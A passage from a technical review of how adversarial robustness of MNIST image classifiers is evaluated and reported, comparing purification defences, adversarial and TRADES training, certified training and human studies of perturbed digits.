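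Adversarial training on FGSM examples gave between 6.0% and 78.6% accuracy under white-box FGSM, depending on the classifier. None of these tables includes a network described as trained on PGD examples, even though Mądry and colleagues had published that method in 2017. The tables therefore compare purifiers with an early or unspecified form of adversarial training.

The attacks differ in their number of steps, whether they target a particular wrong digit, and how they set the Carlini-Wagner constant c. For MNIST, Kalaria and colleagues do not give the PGD step size, which also determines the number of steps in their method.

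**Attacks computed without the purifier.** This difference matters most. Samangouei and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues both ran FGSM at ε = 0.3, so their results show how accuracy varied with the attacker's knowledge:

| Defence | White-box | Black-box | Oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2% to 33.1% | 21.3% to 80.5% | not applicable |
| MagNet | 8.2% to 19.1% | 46.3% to 75.7% | 26.9% to 71.7% |
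| Defense-GAN | 95.6% to 98.9% | 88.4% to 93.6% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

The networks differ between the columns and the oblivious attacks were targeted, so only the large differences are informative. MagNet's accuracy fell below 20% when the attacker differentiated through its reformer, but remained as high as 71.7% when the attacker ignored the defense. Testing MagNet only with oblivious attacks will therefore make it look much stronger. For Defense-GAN, the white-box attack was the weakest of the three because the attacker used poor gradients through the defense's search.

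Copying figures from one paper to another adds further errors. Lindqvist and Izmailov give MagNet's accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 as 0.13%, which they describe as an average of results from the Defense-GAN paper. The four results are fractions, 0.191, 0.082, 0.163 and 0.094, which average 0.1325, or about 13%. The mistake understates MagNet's accuracy by a factor of about 100 in a comparison with their own defence, which they list at 86.72%.

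Lindqvist and Izmailov's defence first reconstructs the image with an autoencoder, then classifies it with the discriminator of a GAN. The discriminator has 20 labels, a real and a fake version of each digit, and the two probabilities for each digit are added to give its score. Lindqvist and Izmailov argue that training the GAN's two networks against each other finds solutions that ordinary gradient descent cannot reach, which should defeat attacks that rely on gradients. But an attacker can still compute gradients through the finished networks, regardless of how they were trained. The paper reports no attack designed against this defence.

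### The lowest accuracy found for each defence

The next table collects the strongest results for each defence, including those from attack papers and recent work on training. Because MagNet and Defense-GAN have results in two norms, they appear twice:

| Budget | Defence | Attack | Result from | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | APuDAE | Counter-attack B, which uses the autoencoder but not the 15 purification steps | Kalaria and colleagues | 97.3% | 85.7% |
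| ℓ∞, 0.1 | PGD training | White-box | Mao and colleagues | 99.47% | 98.97% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | Certified training (TAPS) | White-box | Mao and colleagues | 99.16% | 98.58% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | MagNet, reformer only | White-box FGSM | Samangouei and colleagues | not given | 8.2% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Defense-GAN | Oblivious FGSM | Lin and colleagues | 98% | 83% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | PuVAE | Oblivious FGSM, targeted | Hwang and colleagues | not given | 81.33% |
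| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Minimax defence | FGSM, described as white-box | Lindqvist and Izmailov | not given | 86.72% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | FGSM training, classifier B | White-box FGSM | Samangouei and colleagues | not given | 6.0% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | FGSM training with a random start | White-box AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | 98.50% | 82.93% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | PGD training, challenge network | White-box Guided Local Attack | The MNIST challenge | 98.8% | 88.00% |
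| ℓ∞, 0.3 | PGD training, newer network | White-box AutoAttack | Mao and colleagues | 99.43% | 93.83% |
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | Certified training (TAPS) | White-box | Mao and colleagues | 98.56% | 94.66% |
| ℓ2, mean length 2.25 | MagNet | Grey-box Carlini-Wagner | Carlini and Wagner | 99.1% | at most 1% |
| ℓ2, limit about 4.0 | Defense-GAN | White-box search in the generator's range | Jalal and colleagues | 98.6% | 3% |

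Three of the clean accuracies come from a different test than the accuracy beside them. Meng and Chen measured the 99.1% for MagNet. The 98.6% for Defense-GAN is for the original search settings, under which Jalal and colleagues found 5% accuracy instead of 3%. The 98.8% is for the network in Mądry and colleagues' paper, which probably came from a different training run than the challenge network.

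The ℓ2 rows cannot be ranked against the ℓ∞ rows, because each norm permits changes that the other forbids. The two ℓ2 results also do not show that Defense-GAN is slightly better than MagNet, because the attacker against Defense-GAN could make larger changes and knew the defence's parameters, while the attacker against MagNet had to work from substitutes.

The oblivious and white-box rows at ε = 0.3 are not directly comparable either. Defense-GAN's 83% was measured against oblivious FGSM, while the 82.93% for FGSM training with a random start was measured against AutoAttack, a much more demanding test. An attack that takes Defense-GAN into account could lower its figure a great deal. The 85.7% for APuDAE has a similar weakness and was measured at a smaller budget.

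If one system's accuracy under attack is below another's certified accuracy, the second is more robust, regardless of the attack's strength. Mao and colleagues proved that their TAPS network correctly classifies at least 93.95% of the test digits under every change permitted at ε = 0.3. The Defense-GAN, PuVAE, MagNet and minimax systems in the table all scored lower under attack, even though some faced only weak attacks.

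The same reasoning works at ε = 0.1, where the TAPS network's certified accuracy of 98.52% exceeds APuDAE's 85.7% under attack. These comparisons cover only the systems tested, and a purifier placed in front of a more robust classifier might do better. The newer PGD-trained network also ranks just below the TAPS network at ε = 0.3, with 93.83% under attack against a certified 93.95%. The two cannot be ranked at ε = 0.1, because the PGD-trained network kept 98.97% under attack and Mao and colleagues could not prove a lower bound for it.

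### What a fair comparison requires

Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to cover a variety of ideas and designed a separate attack for each. They read the paper and the code, guessed where the original test might have failed, and revised their attack as results came in. They needed no new techniques. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The designers of twelve defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

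Their attacks were always simpler than the adaptive attacks in the original papers. They recommend attacking the whole defence wherever possible, especially any step that processes the image before classification, and adding extra terms to the loss only if necessary. Counter-attack B on APuDAE instead added a term for the reconstruction error, so the attacker had to balance two goals. An attack on the complete system has only one goal, to make the classifier mislabel the purified image.

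If following the loss gradient is difficult, the attacker can instead alter the input until the classifier's inner layers produce nearly the same values as they do for a real image of another digit. To attack a purified 7, for example, the attacker could try to match a real 3's values in the last hidden layer. The attacker can also use methods that need only the classifier's scores or final decisions. Tramèr and colleagues found that these sometimes work better than gradient-based methods, even when the attacker knows every parameter.

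A defence combined with adversarial training still needs such tests. Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the training attack cannot reliably find examples that get past the added defence, the network never learns to handle them. A purifier in front of a PGD-trained classifier would therefore need a training attack that works through the purifier.

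Together with the guidelines that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019, this advice suggests the following test for the defences on MNIST:

1. Use the same classifier architecture, test digits, norm and budget for every defence.
2. Train the adversarial training baseline on PGD examples at that budget.
3. Give the attacker all parameters and let any wrong digit count as a success. Compute the attack through the purifier, with BPDA if a step has no usable gradient and with EOT if the purifier is random.
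4. Add transferred examples and an attack that uses no gradients. Increase ε until accuracy falls to chance, to check whether the attack works at all.
5. Count a digit as correct only if every attack fails on it, and treat rejections in the same way for all defences.
6. Report the clean accuracy of the complete system.

Such a test would be slow but possible for Defense-GAN. A 100-step PGD attack that averages ten random runs per step needs 1,000 purifications for each digit. At the 0.675 seconds per purification that Samangouei and colleagues measured, attacking 1,000 digits would take almost eight days on one graphics processor, not counting the extra time to compute gradients. At the roughly 0.12 seconds that Hwang and colleagues measured, it would take about a day and a half.

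## Why clean accuracy and robust accuracy have to be reported together

The small undefended network that Hummel and colleagues trained classified 98.63% of clean digits correctly, but only 0.41% under PGD at ε = 0.3. Conversely, no attack can change the output of a classifier that labels every image "1", but that classifier is correct on only 11.35% of the test set (the 1,135 digits that are 1s). Either classifier can look good if a paper reports only its more favorable result.

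### Two sources of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across. The two classifiers above fail for different reasons:

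| Classifier at ε = 0.3 | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 1.37% | at least 98.22% | at least 99.59% |
| Always answers "1" | 88.65% | 0% | 88.65% |

On robust accuracy alone, a constant classifier that labels every image 1 beats some published defences, including Defense-GAN, which scores 3% under the attack by Jalal and colleagues. At ε = 0.5, no classifier can beat it, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey square. A classifier gives that square only one label, so it can be right for the images of at most one digit, and 1 is the most common digit in the test set.

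Zhang and colleagues give an example in which clean accuracy and robust accuracy favour different classifiers. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into segments of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has a clean error of 0%, but every input is within ε of a segment with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same label has a clean error and a robust error of 50%.

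### When accuracy under attack exceeds clean accuracy

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy on the same images, but accuracy under a single attack can if the attack happens to correct an image that the classifier got wrong. A careful attacker avoids this by leaving misclassified images unchanged. If a table still shows higher accuracy under attack, the two figures probably come from different images or counting rules.

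Reporting both accuracies also helps to find mistakes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training at ε = 0.2 to train a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s. They report test accuracy of 70.05% on clean images and 74.65% under attack. The best attack on a linear classifier never raises the score of the correct class, so it cannot correct an error, and the two figures cannot both be right for the same images. On the training images, accuracy was 94.05% clean and 76.05% under attack, which suggests that the 70.05% is the mistake.

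MagNet's results break the rule too. Its accuracy was 99.1% on clean digits and 100.0% under FGSM at ε = 0.005, which changes each pixel by little more than one grey level. On Meng and Chen's test set of 1,000 digits, the classifier got six clean digits wrong without MagNet and nine wrong with it. If they attacked the same 1,000 digits, the system with MagNet classified all nine of those digits correctly after the attack.

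Part of the explanation is that Meng and Chen count a rejection as an error on a clean digit but as a correct decision on an attacked one. Their two detectors each have a false-positive limit of 0.1%, so together they should reject about two of the 1,000 clean test digits. If those two digits were attacked and still rejected, the counting rule alone would turn the two errors into successes.

That leaves about seven digits that MagNet accepted and the classifier mislabelled. MagNet could reach 100.0% under FGSM only if the attack pushed every one of them past a detection threshold or back to its correct label. More likely, Meng and Chen left out the digits that the classifier mislabelled before the attack, as is common. They describe adversarial examples as altered versions of correctly classified images but do not state which digits they attacked. Without the classifier's six errors, three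 errors would remain in total, and false alarms could account for most of them.

Leaving out images that the system misclassified before the attack is legitimate if the paper reports it, since the reader can then multiply the accuracy on the remaining images by clean accuracy to get the accuracy on all images. For a system with 99.4% clean accuracy, the correction is tiny. For one with 82.2%, 90% accuracy on the remaining images is only 74% on the whole test set.

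### Why the rejection rate belongs in the report

A system with a detector has three possible outcomes for each image. Suppose it produces these results:

| Images | Right label | Rejected | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clean digits | 985 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 attacked digits | 600 | 350 | 50 |

Accuracy under attack is 95% under Meng and Chen's rule, which counts rejected adversarial inputs as correct, but 60% if only correct labels count. The first figure might suit a bank that passes rejected cheques to a clerk, while the second is the relevant one for a sorting machine that cannot stop. Reporting all six counts lets readers calculate either figure.

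The false-positive rate matters because a stricter threshold raises accuracy under attack by rejecting more images, including clean ones. On CIFAR-10, MagNet scored 100.0% under FGSM at ε = 0.05, but it lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%, which the FGSM score alone doesn't show.

Even a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If 1,000 out of a million images are adversarial, detectors that reject all of those and 0.2% of clean images will also reject about 2,000 clean images, so about two-thirds of the rejected images are clean.

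### How common attacks must be before a defence pays off

With both accuracies, one can calculate when a defence reduces the total number of errors. If an attacker alters a share p of all inputs, then

expected accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

Let a defence cost ΔC in clean accuracy and gain ΔR in accuracy under attack, compared with no defence. The two systems have the same expected accuracy when

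p = ΔC / (ΔC + ΔR)

In the 2022 comparison by Kalaria and colleagues, the undefended classifier had an accuracy of 0.974 on clean digits and 0.1294 under PGD at ε = 0.1. Their adversarially trained baseline had 0.822 and 0.354. The cost is therefore 0.152 and the gain 0.2246:

p = 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.2246) ≈ 0.40

Both systems are right about 63% of the time when an attacker has altered roughly two in five images. Below that share, this adversarial training baseline causes more errors than it prevents.

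A better-trained network gives a completely different answer. Tsipras and colleagues trained MNIST networks on PGD examples at three budgets. They also trained versions on batches that were half clean and half adversarial. The table compares each with an undefended network:

| Results from | ε | Training | Undefended: clean / under attack | Defended: clean / under attack | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
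| Kalaria and colleagues | 0.1 | Adversarial, method not named | 97.4% / 12.94% | 82.2% / 35.4% | 40% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 0.1 | PGD | 99.31% / 29.45% | 99.36% / 95.05% | better at any p |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 0.2 | PGD | 99.31% / 0.05% | 98.99% / 92.86% | 0.34% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 0.3 | PGD | 99.31% / 0.00% | 97.37% / 89.92% | 2.1% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 0.3 | Half PGD, half clean | 99.31% / 0.00% | 99.17% / 89.51% | 0.16% |

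At the same budget of 0.1, the break-even point falls from 40% of inputs to zero, because the PGD-trained network is at least as accurate on clean digits. Its lead there is only 0.05 points, or five digits, so the two networks are effectively tied without an attack. The 40% therefore reflects one poor baseline, not adversarial training in general.

The formula can also compare two defences. At ε = 0.3, training only on PGD examples scores 0.41 points higher than half-and-half training under attack and 1.80 points lower on clean digits. It has the higher overall accuracy only if more than 81% of inputs are adversarial, but it would rank first in a table that reported only accuracy under attack.

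Attacks are usually rare. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, point out that a self-driving car mostly encounters ordinary street signs, so a designer may decide to do without robustness if it reduces accuracy on those signs. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, the undefended network in the ε = 0.3 row would be right 99.2% of the time and the PGD-trained one 97.4%.

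But the formula weights every error equally, and an error an attacker chooses may do far more damage than a random misreading. If it does ten times as much damage, the gain ΔR counts ten times as much, and the break-even point falls from 40% to 6.3% for the 2022 baseline and from 2.1% to 0.2% for the PGD-trained network at ε = 0.3. The formula also assumes a fixed p, although an attacker who succeeds every time has good reason to attack more often. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a stronger attack could move the break-even point in either direction, depending on which system's accuracy it reduces more.

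### TRADES: choosing the balance during training

Zhang and colleagues built the two kinds of error into a training method called TRADES. Let f(x) be the ten probabilities that the network gives for image x, and k the correct digit. TRADES solves

min over θ: E[ L(f(x), k) + (1/λ) · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image and keeps clean accuracy high. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's output from its output on the clean image. This term does not use the correct label. PGD training instead has a single term, the loss on the attacked image, computed with the correct label.

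The number 1/λ sets the balance. Raising it makes the network's output change less around each image, at some cost in fitting the labels. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the second term as a KL divergence between the network's two sets of probabilities. (The Jensen-Shannon divergence in MagNet's second type of detector is the average of two KL divergences.)

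Suppose a network that chooses between two digits gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The first term is −log 0.9, or 0.105. The KL divergence is

0.9 × log(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.4) ≈ 0.226

With 1/λ = 1, the total loss is 0.33 and the two terms have a similar influence. With 1/λ = 6, the total is 1.46 and the second term makes up more than 90% of it, even though the network classifies both images correctly.

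The second term of the TRADES loss is zero for a classifier that always answers "1", because its output never changes. Only the first term makes the network's output depend on the image. In the example with alternating segments, TRADES approaches this constant classifier as 1/λ grows without limit, and the classifier with perfect clean accuracy as 1/λ goes to zero.

A training step is like one in PGD training, except that the attacker maximises the second term. The attack cannot start at the clean image, because the two outputs are identical there, so the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues add a little random noise to the image first.

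They varied 1/λ on MNIST at ε = 0.1, using a network with two convolutional layers and a white-box PGD attack with 40 steps:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 0.4 | 99.35% | 93.21% |
| 1 | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 3 | 99.24% | 95.57% |
| 5 | 99.16% | 95.65% |

Over the whole range, the network loses 0.25 points of accuracy on clean digits and gains 4.56 under attack, with most of the gain coming early in the range. Going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 0.08 points and raises accuracy under attack by 0.08, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than half of all inputs were adversarial.

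At ε = 0.3, Zhang and colleagues used TRADES with 1/λ = 6 to train a larger network with four convolutional layers. Its accuracy was 99.48% on clean images, 96.07% under PGD with 40 steps and 95.60% with 1,000 steps. A network they trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 99.36% on clean images and 96.01% under the 40-step attack. The TRADES network therefore classified 12 more test images correctly without an attack and six more under the 40-step attack, which is too small a difference to establish that TRADES is the better method on MNIST.

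Zhang and colleagues also report 99.46% accuracy under a Carlini-Wagner attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.005. They match this budget to the Defense-GAN test by Athalye and colleagues, where 0.005 corresponds to a total perturbation length of about 3.9. The networks that Tsipras and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks kept at most 63.73% accuracy at a length of only 2.5. A loss of only two correctly classified digits at 3.9 therefore almost certainly means that the attack failed.

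### The argument that a trade-off is inherent

Training for robustness often lowers clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues argue that this may be unavoidable for some data, even with the best training method and unlimited examples. They prove it for an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one reliable feature, which equals the class label with a probability of, say, 95% and otherwise has the opposite sign. It also has d weak features, where d is large, and each is random noise with standard deviation 1, shifted by a small amount η towards the correct class.

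With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class. The average then has a mean of −0.03, and the same classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

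No classifier can combine the advantages of both. After the attack, a typical input of class +1 has a reliable feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. Some natural inputs of class −1 look exactly the same, namely the 5% whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier has to give the same answer to both. Answering −1 gains accuracy on the rare natural inputs and loses it on the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − d′, robust accuracy is therefore at most

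(0.95 / 0.05) × d′ = 19 d′

A clean accuracy of 96% limits robust accuracy to 76%, and one of 99% limits it to 19%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* says that the altered inputs in this argument are not proper adversarial examples under its definition. With the numbers above, the weak features favour the wrong class by about 66 million to one after the attack, while the reliable feature favours the original class by only 19 to one, so anyone who knew how the data arise would also change the label. An adversarial example on MNIST, by contrast, should still look like the original digit to a person.

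Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in their linear classifiers for 5s and 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels almost uncorrelated with the label. Adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation with the label was above a threshold, and the sum of the absolute weights fell from 41.08 to 13.69. Ordinary training on only the most informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is good evidence for a trade-off in linear classifiers, but it may not apply to deep networks, which can combine pixels nonlinearly.

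### The argument that MNIST digits are far enough apart

Yang and colleagues asked whether the classes in real datasets are close enough to force a choice between clean and robust accuracy. For each MNIST training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest of these ℓ∞ distances was 0.737, and the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label was 0.812.

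An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can therefore never turn two of these training digits with different labels into the same image, since the two changes together cover at most 0.6 of the 0.737 between them. Yang and colleagues prove that a classifier can then be both accurate and robust if it chooses the class nearest to the input. An attacked 7 is at most 0.3 from the 7s and at least 0.437 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

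The proof assumes that the classifier has every image that can occur in each class. A real classifier has only 60,000 examples, and a new 7 could easily differ from all the stored 7s by more than 0.437 at some pixel. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on new digits. They also trained a network with access to the test images, which reached 99.99% clean accuracy and 99.98% under PGD at ε = 0.1. This shows that a network can represent a nearly perfect solution for these images, but not whether it could learn one from the training set alone.

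The two proofs do not contradict each other. In the artificial task, the noise makes the classes overlap, so the separation that Yang and colleagues require is missing. Tsipras and colleagues also allow that a perfect classifier may exist for a real dataset, and argue that networks may still rely on fragile features. The remaining question is how much clean accuracy robust training costs on MNIST in practice:

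| Results from | ε | Training | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 0.1 | PGD | 99.31% | 99.36% |
| Yang and colleagues, smaller network | 0.1 | PGD | 99.20% | 99.31% |
| Yang and colleagues, larger network | 0.1 | PGD | 99.51% | 99.48% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 0.3 | PGD | 99.31% | 97.37% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.3 | PGD | 99.50% | 99.36% |
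| Zhang and colleagues | 0.3 | TRADES | 99.50% | 99.48% |

Clean accuracy does not fall consistently at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.3, the network of Tsipras and colleagues loses almost two points, but the larger one that Zhang and colleagues used loses at most 0.14 points, and the PGD-trained network that Mao and colleagues presented in 2025 keeps 99.43% clean accuracy. On MNIST, the loss seems to come mainly from the network and the training, as Yang and colleagues argue, rather than from the digits.

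Their TRADES results support this. With 1/λ = 6 at ε = 0.1, the smaller network's clean accuracy fell to 97.54%, and it was also less robust than with 1/λ = 1. It reached only 97.50% on its training images, so it was probably too small to satisfy both terms of the loss. With the same setting, the larger network had 99.59% clean accuracy and 98.73% under PGD, its best result under attack.

Certified training still lowers clean accuracy. The interval-trained network that Kaulen and colleagues reported in 2026 had 98.52% clean accuracy at ε = 0.3, about a point below the best PGD-trained networks. It also has a proven robust accuracy of 94.00%, a guarantee that a PGD-trained network lacks.

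### What a complete report contains

A reader needs the following to check or reuse a result:

- Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, both for the complete system and on the same images. If the paper leaves out images that the classifier misread at first, it should give their number.
- The norm and the budget, with the range of pixel values. For an attack without a fixed budget, the lengths of the changes take its place.
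- The attack's steps, step size, restarts and loss, and what the attacker knew about the defence.
- For a system that can reject images, the shares of right labels, rejections and wrong labels, separately for clean and attacked images.
- The same figures for the undefended classifier.
- The number of test images and training runs, and how much the results varied.

The undefended figures matter because they vary widely between tests. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, the accuracy of undefended MNIST networks was 12.94% in Kalaria and colleagues' test, 29.45% in Tsipras and colleagues' test, and 59.83% and 86.01% for Yang and colleagues' two networks. A defence that reached 90% would gain about 77 points over the first network and about four over the last.

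Measured accuracy varies partly because the number of test images is limited. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is 0.3 points with 10,000 digits and almost 1 point with 1,000. Accuracy also varies because a network retrained from a new random start comes out slightly different. The spread that Zhang and colleagues report for TRADES under PGD at ε = 0.1 ranged from 0.03 to 0.19 points, depending on 1/λ. Yang and colleagues trained each network once, so their differences of a few hundredths of a point may be due to chance.

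## How far MNIST results hold for other budgets, norms and datasets

Most of the accuracies above apply to MNIST under ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.1 or 0.3, and they are a poor guide to other budgets, norms and datasets. A PGD-trained network that keeps 88% accuracy at ε = 0.3 falls to 50% at 0.34. An attacker who may set pixels to any value can typically fool it by changing four of them. Mądry and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10 for a budget about a tenth as large. It kept only 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and much of the difference from MNIST comes from the images themselves.

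### Rounding the pixels

MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a defender can remove most small changes by rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification. The 16 grey levels that Hummel and colleagues used left most of an attacker's change in place. With only two levels and a cut-off at 0.5, rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5 to a black or white pixel. At ε = 0.3, it works like this:

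| Original pixel | Values the attacker can reach | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (black) | 0 to 0.3 | always 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.4 | always 0 |
| 0.4 (grey) | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 (white) | 0.7 to 1 | always 1 |

At ε = 0.3, the attacker can flip only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8, which are mostly the grey ones along the edges of the pen strokes. Rounding helps the attacker on these pixels, because raising one from 0.4 to 0.5 uses only a third of the budget but changes the classifier's input from black to white. If a digit had 60 such pixels, the attacker could choose among 2⁶⁰ versions of its outline, but could not change the background or the middle of each stroke. At ε = 0.1, the attacker can flip only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6. Just above ε = 0.5, the attacker can flip every pixel.

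Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, trained and tested an ordinary convolutional network on rounded images, without adversarial training. It kept 64% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under the most effective of many attacks on each image, while the same kind of network without rounding kept 0%.

Rounding pixels at 0.5 doesn't work for colour photographs, whose pixel values are spread over the whole scale. It would erase most of the picture, and many pixels would be close enough to the cut-off for an attacker to flip.

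PGD training on MNIST produces something similar to rounding, through thresholds in the first layer of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained. This network's advantage over rounding depends on the measure, although Schott and colleagues claim that it does little better. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy is 88%, against 64% for rounding. But the median size of the smallest successful change, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, is 0.34 for both. The PGD-trained network loses 38 points of accuracy between 0.30 and 0.34, so its large lead exists mainly at the budget it was trained for.

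### Other norms

Schott and colleagues attacked the public MNIST challenge network and several others under three norms. They designed two of the classifiers, ABS and Binary ABS, themselves. Some of their attacks need no gradients, and they recorded the smallest successful change to each image. The table gives accuracy at a fixed budget, with the median smallest change in brackets.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
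|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 0% (0.08) | 8% (1.1) | 19% (9) |
| Rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% (0.34) | 3% (0.9) | 38% (11) |
| PGD-trained for ℓ∞ | 98.8% | 88% (0.34) | 35% (1.4) | 0% (4) |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% (0.23) | 80% (2.3) | 78% (22) |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% (0.44) | 39% (1.3) | 82% (36) |

Fooling the PGD-trained network takes only slightly larger changes in ℓ2 than fooling the undefended one. In ℓ0 it is less robust than the undefended network, and changing four pixels is usually enough to fool it. Turning random pixels black or white fools it after a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the undefended network.

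The thresholds are a likely explanation. During training, no pixel changed by more than 0.3, so the network was not trained to resist larger changes. If an attacker turns a black pixel white, a filter that computes max(0, x − 0.3) passes on 0.7 of the change. An ℓ2 attacker can do this too, since fully flipping two pixels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of only 1.41.

Mądry and colleagues had reported much better results in ℓ2, with what they called quite good accuracy under PGD at a budget of 4.5. Their results were better because PGD relies on the network's gradients, and the later test shows that a gradient attack misses most of the adversarial examples. At a budget of 1.5, the iterative gradient attack left accuracy at 88%, but the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's final decisions, lowered it to 37%.

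### Classifying by reconstruction

The ABS classifier of Schott and colleagues, short for analysis by synthesis, uses ten variational autoencoders, each trained on images of a single digit. To classify an image x, it searches for the best match that each decoder can draw. Digit c receives the score

s_c(x) = max over z: −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − penalty(z)

where G_c(z) is the image that decoder c draws from the code z, σ is a fixed number, and the penalty is larger for unusual codes. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random codes and takes 50 gradient steps from the best one. The digit with the highest score wins. Binary ABS also rounds every pixel at 0.5 first and adjusts the ten scores slightly.

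The search resembles Defense-GAN's but is not followed by a separate classifier. Schott and colleagues consider the separate classifier the weak point of purifiers, because cleaning the image does not make the classifier itself less vulnerable.

This design also limits how much a small change can achieve. Let d_y be the distance from the image to the best match for the right digit, and d_c the distance to the best match for the closest wrong one. A change of ℓ2 length ε can increase d_y by at most ε and reduce d_c by at most ε. Leaving out the penalty, the answer stays the same as long as

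d_y + ε < d_c − ε, or ε < (d_c − d_y) / 2

If the distances are 4 and 6, no change shorter than 1 can alter the answer. With the penalty included, the guaranteed length for ABS averages 0.69 over the test set. This is an estimate, not a strict proof, because it assumes the search found the closest match for every wrong digit.

ABS's reliance on ℓ2 distance also explains why it does badly under ℓ∞ attacks. A change of 0.3 at every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 8.4, far more than the median of 2.3 that fools ABS. Binary ABS keeps 77% accuracy because rounding removes most of such a change. But rounding also lets an attacker flip grey edge pixels with small changes, and Binary ABS is much weaker than ABS under ℓ2 attacks.

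Schott and colleagues warn that the search prevents an attacker from computing gradients, which could make ABS look more robust than it is. They therefore estimated gradients numerically. They also designed an attack for ABS that moves the image 1% at a time towards the best match for the strongest wrong digit.

The exact gradient is easier to obtain than this suggests. By Danskin's theorem, the attacker can treat the best code z* as fixed, just as adversarial training treats the attacked image as fixed. The gradient is then

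∇s_c(x) = (G_c(z*) − x) / σ²

An attacker can raise a wrong digit's score relative to the right one's by moving the image along the difference between the two digits' best matches. PGD could use this direction with one classification per step. The published ABS figures don't include such an attack, so they may be too high.

There is also little evidence that ABS would work on harder images. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, it reached only 54% accuracy without any attack.

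### Changes that turn one digit into another

Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label. This assumes that no change within the budget turns the image into a different digit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested this assumption with human readers.

For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted training images of other digits, chose the one closest to the test digit, and used it to alter the digit within the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and clean digits. A digit counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new label:

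| Alteration | Share of digits that people read as another digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by program | 21% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by program | 37% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.4, by hand | 88% |
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels, by program | 55% |

This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that training images of different digits always differ by more than 0.7 at some pixel, because they measured distances between images in the dataset. A long stroke with a brightness of 0.3 hardly ever occurs in MNIST, but a person can see it and may read it as part of the digit.

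A network that ignores all changes of up to 0.3 also ignores such strokes. Tramèr and colleagues took the images that people read as a new digit and checked how often each classifier agreed with them:

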